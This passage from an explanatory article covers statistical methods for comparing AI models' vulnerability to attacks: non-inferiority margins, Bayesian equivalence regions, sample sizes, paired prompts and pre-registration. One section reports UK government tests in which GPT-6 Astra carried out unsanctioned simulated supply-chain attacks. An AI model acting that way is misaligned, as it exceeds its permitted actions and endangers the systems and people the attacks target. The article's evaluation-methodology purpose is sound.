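Requiring proof of non-inferiority reverses the incentive. With 100 attacks per model, a candidate exactly as safe as the deployed model has only about a one in five chance of passing, so the developer has to pay for a larger evaluation. That seems fairer for most releases, because the developer controls the model and chooses how many attacks to run, while other people bear most of the risk. An extra thousand automated attacks usually cost little compared with training a model, although attacks by skilled people can be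 expensive.

The main objection is that holding the candidate back for lack of data may do more harm than releasing it, if it fixes a dangerous fault in the deployed model or brings large benefits to users. A developer that finds the usual standard too strict can raise the permitted error rate from 5% to, say, 20%, while keeping the burden of proof on itself. This is more transparent than changing the margin, which should depend only on the consequences of the difference. The developer can also choose a limited release with close monitoring, provided it can withdraw the model.

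The burden of proof should also depend on who makes the claim. If an outside researcher says that a new model is materially worse than its predecessor, a minimum-effect test is the appropriate standard, and the 10-against-21 result would not meet it. If a company advertises a materially safer model, it should show that the odds ratio is below a margin that is itself less than 1. In both cases, whoever makes the claim supplies the evidence. Releasing a model also rests on a claim that the model is safe enough.

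Careless measurement makes non-inferiority tests easier to pass. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time against the deployed model and 10% of the time against the candidate, an odds ratio of 2.11. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of responses from each model, the measured rates become 14% and 18%, and the odds ratio falls to 1.35. With 5,000 attacks per model, those measured rates would pass a non-inferiority test at the 5% level (p = 0.03). Attacks too weak to succeed against either model can also hide a difference. One safeguard is to include a third model that the developer knows to be materially more vulnerable to attack. If the evaluation does not show that model to be worse, a pass for the candidate is little evidence that the candidate is not materially worse.

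### A difference that was both significant and equivalent

Results like the one in the table's first row occur in real evaluations. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared six models with and without scaffolds, which are programs that control what prompts a model receives and what happens to its answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered test questions in four configurations:

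- Direct: the model receives the question and answers it.
- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

The questions came from four sets of tests covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's stated opinions, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). None measured attack success directly. After exclusions, the analysis included 60,112 scored responses.

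Before collecting the data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. Gringras argues that 2 points is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision, and that it is also less than the gap between models on any of the tests. The first argument is the right kind, although an estimate of the consequences of a 2-point loss would strengthen it. The second is weaker, for the same reason as Aledhari and colleagues' comparison with the gap between AI systems.

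Models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time with direct prompting and 75.1% with ReAct. The difference of 0.8 points was statistically significant (p = 0.017, after Holm's correction for three comparisons). Its 90% interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3 points, well within the equivalence margin, so ReAct was also equivalent to direct prompting. The multi-agent scaffold gave almost the same result. With a margin of 1 point, neither scaffold would have passed the equivalence test.

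Whether ReAct had a significant effect depended on details that mattered little for the decision. Gringras's intervals account for the fact that every configuration received largely the same questions. Treating the responses as independent widens the 95% interval to between −1.7 and +0.2 points, so the effect is no longer significant, but the 90% interval still lies within the margin. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which Gringras had also used to build much of the testing software, changed the estimate to −0.5 points and the p-value to 0.16.

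Map-reduce lowered the rate of safe responses by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions. The whole interval is far beyond the 2-point margin. The odds of an unsafe response were 1.56 times as high as with direct prompting (95% interval 1.47 to 1.64). Because this interval extends below 1.5, the effect would not have passed a minimum-effect test with an odds-ratio margin of 1.5. That margin is stricter than the 2-point margin, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.11 at the pooled baseline.

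Even a difference shown to exceed the margin may result from how the models were tested. Three of the four sets used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it passed on parts of a question. In a follow-up on 200 questions with five models, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The test established that scores fell by more than 2 points, but not how much of that fall was a loss of safety.

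### What the pooled result hid

Results also differed widely between the sets of questions, even though the pooled result passed the equivalence test. The table gives the change from direct prompting in percentage points, with 90% intervals. Negative numbers mean fewer safe responses, and bold marks the results that passed the test.

| Questions | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
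| Social bias | **−0.2 (−0.7 to 0.3)** | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | **0.3 (−1.1 to 1.7)** | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 0.2 (−1.5 to 2.1) |
| Misconceptions | **0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3)** | 4.1 (3.2 to 5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| Refusals | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | **−0.5 (−1.2 to 0.3)** | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.4) |

Only 4 of the 12 comparisons were equivalent. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because a 4.1-point gain on misconceptions and a smaller gain on sycophancy offset much of a 7.6-point loss on social bias. The pooled change depended on the number of questions in each set. If half of all questions had been about social bias, with the rest split equally among the other three sets, the pooled change would have been −2.8 points, outside the margin.

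The one-sided non-inferiority test is the relevant one for someone who cares only about losses of safety. On these intervals, 8 of the 12 comparisons would pass it, including the sizeable improvements that failed the two-sided equivalence test. In each of the other 4, the whole interval is below −2 points, so the loss exceeds the margin and none of the 12 results is inconclusive.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, even within a single set of questions. Map-reduce changed the pooled sycophancy result by less than half a percentage point. But Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when it answered directly and 32.2% of the time with map-reduce, while Llama 4 improved from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average would not have been useful to a company using Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras calls the multi-agent scaffold's overall equivalence "misleading" in *I Used Safety Benchmarks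 to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a post about an earlier version of the analysis.

A developer should therefore test the model it will deploy against the margin separately for each kind of harm that matters. If every category must pass a non-inferiority test before release, running several tests does not increase the chance of approving a model that is unacceptable in some category, because that category still has to pass. It does increase the chance of holding back a good model. The margin also needs to suit each category's baseline. Gringras notes that 2 points mean something different at a safety rate of 98% than at 70%. A 2-point fall from 98% doubles the rate of unsafe responses, while the same fall from 70% raises it by a fifteenth.

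### The Bayesian region of practical equivalence

Bayesian statistics offers a similar method. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value of the odds ratio is before the experiment. The analyst then combines the prior with the data to get a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. The 95% highest density interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, and every value inside it has a higher probability density than any value outside.

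Kruschke (2018), in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values*, explains a rule that compares this interval with a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects around "no difference" that are too small to matter. The analyst rejects "no difference" if the whole interval is outside the region, accepts it for practical purposes if the whole interval is inside, and otherwise withholds judgement.

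With a prior so broad that it barely affects the result, the highest density intervals for the log odds ratio are almost the same as the 95% confidence intervals in the table of four results. For a region of practical equivalence from 0.67 to 1.5, the rule is to accept equivalence for 250 against 300, reject it for 100 against 190 and leave the other two results undecided. One of those two is 10 against 21, which is significant in the ordinary test. These decisions agree with those from the tests against the margin.

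#### The default region

Software and textbooks often use a region of ±0.1. The R package bayestestR and the online textbook chapter *Testing via posterior estimation* both give examples with these limits. For a difference between averages measured in standard deviations, 0.1 is half of what Cohen called a small effect. Multiplying by π/√3 (about 1.81), the standard deviation of the standard logistic distribution used in logistic regression, converts the limits to log odds. The region becomes ±0.18, or odds ratios from 0.83 to 1.20.

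With this region, the result of 250 against 300 is undecided, because its interval of 1.02 to 1.44 extends past 1.20. But the region is not based on the harm attacks do. In the earlier example of a release worth $1 million a year, the minimum meaningful odds ratio was 3.06 at a baseline of 1% and 1.08 at a baseline of 50%. The default of 1.20 would be far too strict in the first case and too lenient in the second.

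Sometimes any sensible region around zero gives the same verdict, as in the textbook chapter's example, where the interval runs from 1.45 to 1.97 standard deviations. For closer cases, *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, an online companion to Kruschke's textbook, recommends reporting how much of the posterior falls within regions of different widths, which lets readers apply their own margins. For 250 against 300, the share is 45% for a region that ends at 1.2, 79% at 1.3, 95% at 1.4 and 99% at 1.5.

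#### When the verdicts differ

Kruschke's rule is slightly stricter than the usual equivalence test because it uses a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. If 315 of 5,000 attacks on the candidate succeed, the equivalence test shows equivalence at a margin of 1.5, but the Bayesian interval extends to 1.52, so the result is inconclusive under Kruschke's rule.

The interval can also depend on the scale. For 10 against 21, it runs from 1.06 to 5.39 if the analyst calculates it for the logarithm of the odds ratio and converts the ends back, but from 0.84 to 4.84 if calculated for the odds ratio itself. An ordinary confidence interval calculated on the log scale and converted back does not have this problem, because the conversion leaves the same share of probability on each side. A developer using the Bayesian rule should specify the scale beforehand.

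The prior can make a much larger difference. Suppose a developer believes that new versions rarely differ much from old ones and uses a normal prior for the log odds ratio, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The previously inconclusive result of 25 against 30 now gives an interval from 0.78 to 1.47. This is inside the region from 0.67 to 1.5, so it meets the rule for accepting practical equivalence. But the prior's own 95% interval is 0.68 to 1.48, so the candidate would have passed even if the developer had run no attacks. A prior like this shifts the burden of proof, as changing the test does, but the shift is harder to see.

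Bayes factors, another Bayesian method, measure how much the data change the odds between two hypotheses, such as that the odds ratio is inside the region or outside it. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) for testing* (Liao, Midya and Berg, 2019) formally connects this approach to Kruschke's rule, but the two can still lead to different conclusions. The earlier result of 25 against 30 is an example. Under a broad normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the data multiply the odds that the true value is between 0.67 and 1.5 by 8, which many analysts would count as moderate evidence for equivalence. With a standard deviation of 3, the factor rises to 27 because the broader prior makes the region less probable at the start. The posterior hardly changes, so Kruschke's rule is inconclusive under both priors.

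The posterior also gives the probability that the true odds ratio exceeds 1.5, which all these verdicts leave out. With a very broad prior, this probability is about 22% for the result of 25 against 30 and 87% for 10 against 21. Both results are undecided under the rule, but a developer that had to act before collecting more data would have much stronger grounds for holding back the second candidate.

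## What typical sample sizes can show

Two of the four results compared with a margin of 1.5 did not support a decision. One came from 100 attacks per model and the other from 500, and many published evaluations are about that size. Before running an evaluation, a developer can calculate which odds ratios it could detect and whether it could show that an acceptable candidate is within the margin.

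### How large evaluations usually are

The best-known public collections of attacks are small. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, StrongREJECT 313, and HarmBench 400 in text form. AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, has 110 basic tasks, or 440 counting variations. AgentDojo combines a smaller number of user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 prompt-injection cases.

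Tests in which an agent works through many steps are often smaller still, because each run takes time and money. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable computer 100 times each. Cost and time determined that number, not a power calculation. Earlier studies typically had far fewer runs, between 1 and 10 per model, according to a survey Erdem cites. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks with 122 runs in total, or about nine for each model on each network.

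Ten runs per model can detect only very large differences. If all ten attacks on one model fail, at least five of the ten on the other must succeed for Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, to give p < 0.05.

With 100 runs per model, large differences can go undetected. In Erdem's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into one of the services in 92 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 83. The p-value was 0.09 before correction for multiple tests, and Erdem reports the difference as not significant. But the odds ratio is 2.4, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 5.7, so Gemini may well be a much more reliable attacker.

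Readers often have no interval that would show them this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers presenting benchmarks report any statistics.

### How many attacks it takes to detect an odds ratio

The standard formula for the number of attacks per model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [1/(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(p₂(1 − p₂))] / [log(odds ratio)]²

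Here p₁ is the baseline rate and p₂ is the candidate's rate at the odds ratio the developer wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.84. The terms in the first square brackets come from the standard error of the log odds ratio. With n attacks, a model with success rate p has about np successes and n(1 − p) failures, so it contributes 1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) to the square of that standard error, which simplifies to 1/(np(1 − p)).

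At a baseline rate of 10%, an odds ratio of 1.5 means a candidate rate of 14.3%. The bracketed sum is 11.1 + 8.2 = 19.3 and the squared logarithm of 1.5 is 0.164, so n is 7.85 × 19.3 / 0.164, or about 920 attacks on each model.

Solving the formula for the odds ratio gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a sample of a given size detects with the stated power. At a 10% baseline and 80% power:

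| Attacks per model | Detectable odds ratio | Candidate's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 35% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 26% |
| 250 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 500 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 1.2 | 12% |

An evaluation with 100 attacks per model detects a rise from 10% to 26% four times out of five and usually misses smaller rises. The first row is only a rough guide because 50 attacks would produce about five successes on the deployed model.

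These figures are for detecting that the candidate is worse at all. A non-inferiority test is one-sided, so z₁ is 1.645. The denominator is the squared difference between the log of the margin and the log of the true odds ratio. The next table shows the requirements for both tests at an odds ratio of 1.5. Its last column assumes that the two models are equally vulnerable.

| Baseline rate | Attacks per model to detect 1.5 | Attacks per model to show non-inferiority at 1.5 |
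|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390 | 301 |
| 10% | 920 | 836 |
| 5% | 1,710 | 1,580 |
| 1% | 8,070 | 7,600 |
| 0.1% | 79,700 | 75,300 |

At low baselines, the number of successful attacks on the deployed model needed to detect an odds ratio of 1.5 hardly depends on the baseline. It is about 92 at a baseline of 10%, 81 at 1% and 80 at 0.1%. A developer can therefore quickly check whether an evaluation of a well-defended model was large enough by counting the successful attacks. If there were only ten, the evaluation was far too small to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, however many attacks it included.

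The number of attacks needed to show non-inferiority depends heavily on the candidate's true vulnerability. At a 10% baseline, a candidate with a true odds ratio of 0.8 needs about 380 attacks per model, an equally vulnerable candidate needs 836, and one with a true odds ratio of 1.2 needs about 2,580. A developer that expects its candidate to be slightly worse but acceptable should plan for the largest of these numbers.

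### Reading a result against a threshold of 1.5

A developer can also work out in advance which results would lead to which decision. The next table assumes that 10% of attacks on the deployed model succeed and uses 90% intervals. The candidate passes the non-inferiority test if the number of successful attacks on it is at most the value in the third column. It fails decisively, according to the minimum-effect test, if that number is at least the value in the fourth column.

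| Attacks per model | Successes on deployed model | Release: at most | Hold back: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| 250 | 25 | 22 | 52 |
| 500 | 50 | 52 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 116 | 173 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 653 | 779 |

With 100 attacks per model, any number of successes from 7 to 24 is inconclusive. A candidate with the same count as the deployed model does not pass, because the data would still be compatible with an odds ratio well above 1.5. To pass, the candidate needs far fewer successful attacks against it than the deployed model has. With 250 attacks per model it still needs slightly fewer, and an equal count is enough only with about 500 or more.

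A small evaluation is therefore useful mainly for detecting large increases in attack success. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed against the candidate model and 10 of 100 succeed against the deployed model, the developer can skip a larger test.

With 5,000 attacks per model, a rule that uses the threshold clears candidates with 561 to 653 successes, while a rule based on significance alone would hold them back. The undecided range also shrinks to attack success rates between 13.1% and 15.6%.

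### Why significant results from small samples exaggerate

Suppose the candidate's true odds ratio is 1.5 at a baseline of 10%. With 100 attacks per model, the observed odds ratio must reach about 2.4 to be significant, so any significant result that shows the candidate to be worse greatly overstates the difference. A developer that considers only significant results will ignore estimates close to the truth.

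| Attacks per model | Chance of a significant result | Average significant odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 3.0 |
| 250 | 31% | 2.1 |
| 500 | 54% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 1.5 |

(The averages are on the log scale.) Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this exaggeration a type M error, for magnitude. They also describe type S errors, in which a significant estimate has the wrong sign. With 100 attacks per model, about 1% of the significant results in this example would make the more vulnerable model look safer. They recommend estimating both risks using a plausible effect size from outside the study, since the study's own estimate may be exaggerated.

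The exaggeration matters when a developer converts the estimate into losses. If there are 100,000 attacks a year, 10% succeed at baseline, and each success costs $500, a true odds ratio of 1.5 adds $2.1 million to annual losses. An estimate of 3.0 would put the increase at $7.5 million, and the developer might abandon a release worth $4 million.

Estimates from passed non-inferiority tests are exaggerated in the other direction. With 100 attacks per model and 10 successes on the deployed model, every candidate that passes has an observed odds ratio of 0.57 or less. Some of them will be exactly as vulnerable as the deployed model, so the developer may release them but should not advertise that they nearly halve the odds of a successful attack.

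Reporting the estimate and interval for every comparison avoids selecting results by their significance. A developer can also repeat a surprising comparison with new attacks and use only the second estimate to judge the size of the difference.

### Small counts and zeros

All these calculations treat the estimates as normally distributed because, by the central limit theorem, averages of many independent results approach a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but fails for small, specialised ones, where it usually makes the error bars far too short.

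In simulations, Arawjo measured how often a nominal 95% interval for a single success rate contains the true value. These are averages over twelve true rates from 2% to 98%:

| Number of items | Simple normal formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

The shortfall was smaller when Arawjo drew the samples from real benchmark results, where the simple formula reached 85% with 15 items and 95% with 100. Many of those benchmarks have success rates closer to 50%, while attacks on a well-defended model rarely succeed. If the true rate is 2%, 50 attacks produce no successes 36% of the time, and the simple formula does not work in those cases.

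Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results many times, does not help, because resampling 50 failures can only produce more sets of 50 failures. Arawjo found in simulations that the ordinary bootstrap interval did about as badly as the simple formula, and advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

Zero counts make an odds ratio even harder to estimate. Suppose no attack succeeds in 100 attempts on either model. After adding one half to every cell, the odds ratio is 1, but its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 51, so the developer cannot apply a relative threshold to such data.

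The developer can still test whether the candidate's attack success rate is below a ceiling. If n independent attacks all fail, the upper 95% confidence limit for the success rate is roughly 3/n, so 100 attacks without a success show that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 2% would take 149.

### Repeated attempts at the same prompts

A developer that has only 100 prompts may try each one 50 times and report 5,000 attacks. How many independent attacks these are worth depends on the within-prompt correlation, which measures how similar the outcomes of attempts at the same prompt are. It is 1 if every prompt either always or never succeeds, and 0 if all prompts are equally likely to succeed. With m attempts per prompt,

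equivalent number of independent attacks = total attempts / [1 + (m − 1) × correlation]

For a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the 5,000 attempts are worth about 196 independent attacks. Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions:

| Attempts per prompt | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
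| 50 | 5,000 | 196 |

Unlimited attempts would raise the effective sample size only from 196 to 200. If the developer analysed the results as 5,000 independent attacks, it would believe it could detect an odds ratio of 1.2 at a 10% baseline. With the equivalent of 196 independent attacks on each model, the smallest odds ratio it could detect is actually about 2.3.

Arawjo measured a median correlation of about 0.75 for models answering ordinary benchmark questions, so assuming 0.5 isn't pessimistic. At 0.75, 100 prompts can never provide more information than 133 independent attacks. The correlation may be different for attacks, so a developer should estimate it from a pilot test.

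Different prompts can also resemble one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error was 0.44 points if the calculation treated the questions as independent and 1.34 if it allowed for shared passages. With a standard error three times as large, the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. Attack collections have the same structure when they put one harmful request into several templates or languages, as AgentHarm does with its variations.

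A developer still needs repeated attempts to study persistent attackers, but when comparing two models, it learns more by putting the same effort into testing new prompts.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's responses are, as a way to avoid repeated attempts. At a temperature of zero, a prompt that succeeds 60% of the time may succeed every time, and one that succeeds 40% of the time may never succeed. The variation between attempts becomes variation between prompts, which repetition cannot reduce. The developer is also no longer testing the model as users will encounter it.

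### Using the same prompts for both models

Differences between prompts do less damage if both models face the same ones. A hard prompt then lowers both success rates, and much of its effect cancels out of the comparison. Suppose that a developer tries 500 prompts once on each model:

| | Succeeded on deployed model | Failed on deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on candidate | 40 | 25 |
| Failed on candidate | 10 | 425 |

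The success rates are 13% for the candidate and 10% for the deployed model. If each model had received its own 500 prompts, the p-value would be 0.14. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 35 prompts on which the outcomes differed. The candidate did worse on 25 of them and the deployed model did worse on 10, which gives p = 0.011.

The overall odds ratio is 1.34 whether the prompts are separate or paired. Its 95% interval would run from 0.91 to 1.99 with separate prompts, and runs from 1.07 to 1.69 with pairing. Getting the narrower interval with separate prompts would take nearly three times as many attacks. The paired interval still includes the margin of 1.5, so the result is undecided, but pairing brings the developer much closer to an answer without running more attacks.

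Paired data also give a second odds ratio, 25/10 = 2.5, which compares the models on the same prompt. It is a conditional odds ratio, like those from a mixed model, and it is larger than the overall odds ratio of 1.34 for the same reason they are. A threshold chosen for overall success rates applies to the overall odds ratio.

Pairing can make a small difference much easier to detect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested Claude Sonnet 4 on two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, which differed in the applicant's religion. Approval rates differed by 3.7 percentage points, with p = 0.0000009. That p-value implies that the decision changed for only about 350 applications. If each version had used a different set of 2,500 applications, with approval rates near 50%, the same difference would have given a p-value of about 0.009.

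Miller brought this advice to language-model evaluation, along with a formula for planning paired tests:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(V + A/K + B/K) / n]

n is the number of questions, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each question. V measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. Pairing reduces V if the models tend to do badly on the same questions. A and B measure how much each model's answers to a single question vary.

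In Miller's example, with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Pairing does not cause this fall, because both figures already include it. The example also contains a slip. It sets V at 1/9, but the stated assumptions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, give 1/12. The corrected figures, with those for separate questions added, are:

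| Answers per question | Separate questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 10 | 8.9 points | 6.8 points |

Pairing helps more when each model answers each question several times, because averaging the answers reduces the random variation that pairing cannot cancel. Even unlimited answers per question would lower the last figure only to 5.7 points. The same error affects Miller's recommendation that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the corrected number is 727.

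Pairing has two limits in tests of attacks. If the testers developed their prompts by trial and error against the deployed model, the prompts exploit that model's particular weaknesses, and the candidate will look safer than it is. The choice of interval also matters in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian method for paired results, but in Arawjo's simulations its coverage fell to 89% in the worst case, while coverage of the older Bonett–Price interval never fell below 92%.

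### How many items an equivalence claim needs

Paired data are also the best basis for claims that two models are practically the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected 1,707 paired comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The share of items whose outcome changed was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

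The number of items needed to show equivalence depends on how often the two models' outcomes differ. The paper's formula is

items needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of items with different outcomes / margin²

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the typical share is 14%. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the formula gives 2,164 items. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples that to 8,656. Treating the two runs as independent samples would require 7,727 items at the 2-point margin.

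The paper describes these numbers as sufficient for 80% power if the true difference is zero, but the power appears to be nearer 60%. An equivalence test succeeds only if both of its one-sided tests succeed. With the value 0.842, each one-sided test fails 20% of the time when the true difference is zero. They cannot both fail at this sample size, so the equivalence test fails 40% of the time. For 80% power, each one-sided test can fail only 10% of the time, which means replacing 0.842 with 1.282. MMLU then needs about 3,000 items.

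The original formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only one bound. Suppose two models each have an attack success rate of 10% and their outcomes differ on 7% of prompts. Showing that the candidate is less than 2 percentage points worse takes about 1,080 prompts if both models get the same ones, or about 2,780 per model if they get different ones.

Few developers who claim equivalence do any such calculation. The paper also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and none released the item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim. The paper doesn't call any of the claims false, but it argues that nobody can check them and that more data would not help until someone states how large a difference would matter.

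### Supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra

A small sample can be enough to detect a large effect. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software or services that the real target depends on. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, tested without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

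The precision of the comparison depends on the number of runs as well as the percentages. Attack rates of 29% and 6% could come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs per model, or from 28 and 6 attacks in 96 runs per model. The odds ratio is 6.2 in both cases, but its 95% interval is 1.6 to 23 with 48 runs per model and 2.4 to 16 with 96.

Either sample would pass a minimum-effect test with a margin of 1.5 (p = 0.018 with 48 runs), which supports the claim that Astra is materially more prone to such attacks. The size of the effect remains very uncertain. The conclusion is also very uncertain if the runs repeated a few scenarios. If the 48 runs carried only as much information as 24 independent ones, the p-value against the margin would be 0.07. A published rate should therefore come with the number of runs and the number of distinct scenarios.

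### A biology trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial, with 153 participants, of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could also serve harmful purposes. On its main measure, 5.2% of those with access to language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. The only counts that fit these rates and the total are 4 successes among 77 people with access and 5 among 76 without.

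The odds ratio is 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 3.0, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the odds of success by four-fifths or tripling them. The trial cannot rule out a doubling of the odds (one-sided p = 0.09), which matters if a doubling would change a decision about safeguards. With so few successes, an exact method would leave more uncertainty.

The trial was carefully designed, with preregistered plans and independent judges, and the researchers describe it as the largest public randomized trial of its kind. But it had only nine successes, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. Detecting that with 80% power from a baseline of 6.6% would have required about 416 people in each group.

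If the outcome had been easier to achieve, so that half the participants without language models succeeded, about 139 people per group would have been enough to detect the same odds ratio. Researchers could get such an outcome by scoring a single laboratory step instead of the main measure, but they would then have to show that help with that step makes a dangerous result more likely.

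## What has to be fixed before the experiment

A large sample does not settle a decision if the developer picks the threshold after seeing the results. In the comparison of 250 and 300 successes in 5,000 attacks per model, the odds ratio was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.44. Three thresholds give three different conclusions from these data. The last column of the table shows the loss per successful attack that would justify each threshold if the release is worth $1 million a year, attackers make 100,000 attempts and the baseline success rate is 5%.

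| Threshold chosen afterwards | Conclusion | Loss per success that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | Materially worse | $21,000 |
| 1.1 | Inconclusive | $2,100 |
| 1.5 | Negligible difference | $430 |

A developer that wants to release the candidate can justify doing so without lying. Losses of $430 and $2,100 per fraud are both believable, and the developer may find the lower figure more convincing once it knows that figure permits the release. If it would accept either 1.1 or 1.5 as the threshold after seeing the results, it is in practice testing against 1.5, because every candidate that passes at 1.1 also passes at 1.5. A developer that always sets the threshold just above the interval will never hold back a candidate.

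### What pre-registration prevents

Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, the data to be collected and the analysis before seeing any results, in a dated record that nobody can change unnoticed. Readers can then tell whether a threshold was set before the data came in. Pre-registration is still rare in this field. The audit of 16 equivalence claims about compressed models found no margin declared in advance.

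*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which compares old and new versions of language models that score research proposals, gives an example of pre-registration. Before each of six stages, the researchers froze the settings, prompts and analysis code and stored a hash of them, a short code that no longer matches the files if anyone alters them. Developers who need to keep their attack prompts secret could use the same method by publishing the hash before the test and showing the prompts to an auditor later.

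Under the plan, a simple conversion formula had to remove at least two-thirds of the average gap between the old and new judges' scores. Instead, it widened the gap for both model families tested. Because the two-thirds criterion was already on record, the researchers could not lower it afterwards and call the formula a partial success.

Pre-registration also separates planned tests from findings that come from exploring the data. In an unplanned analysis, giving the judges a short list of each proposal's defects seemed to narrow the gap by 0.21 standard deviations more than giving them a mismatched list. The researchers then registered a replication with a third model family and found an effect of −0.08, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33. Because that interval includes both 0 and 0.21, the replication neither confirmed nor refuted the original finding.

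A registered plan can still change, and the same project logged 17 amendments. According to the paper, the researchers documented each one before seeing the results it affected, and readers can check the log. They admit that they formalized the thresholds in their recommended test for new judges only after some of the data existed. They then froze those thresholds and applied them to two new pairs of models, which is a reasonable way to use thresholds suggested by earlier results.

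Pre-registration does not make a threshold sensible. The 10-point margin in the study of AI agents that plan first was set before the analysis, but the archived materials gave no reason for it. Registration also does not correct a faulty judge or enlarge a small sample. A developer can still run the evaluation privately before registering it, or register five evaluations and publish one. An outside body that holds the registrations and expects a report on each would make selective publication harder.

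### Margins taken from the data

Instead of choosing a margin, some researchers report the smallest one their data would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports exclusion bounds of this kind and does not call them findings of equivalence.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, takes the same approach and presents it as an advantage. The study altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured their answers by AUROC, the probability that a run with an alteration gets a higher detection score than a run without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 11,216 paired trials the result was about 0.5007, and Ferrara reports that the advantage over guessing is below 0.15 percentage points, calling this the tightest margin the data support. It is calculated as

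tightest margin = distance of the estimate from chance + z × standard error

where z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. Ferrara argues that this takes the choice of margin out of the researcher's hands.

Reporting the tightest margin the candidate would pass is a sound way to present results. This margin is the end of the confidence interval farther from "no difference", and readers can compare it with their own. For 250 against 300 successes, it is an odds ratio of 1.40. Readers who had already chosen a margin of 1.5 can conclude that the candidate passes, but those who had chosen 1.2 can conclude only that it has not been shown to pass.

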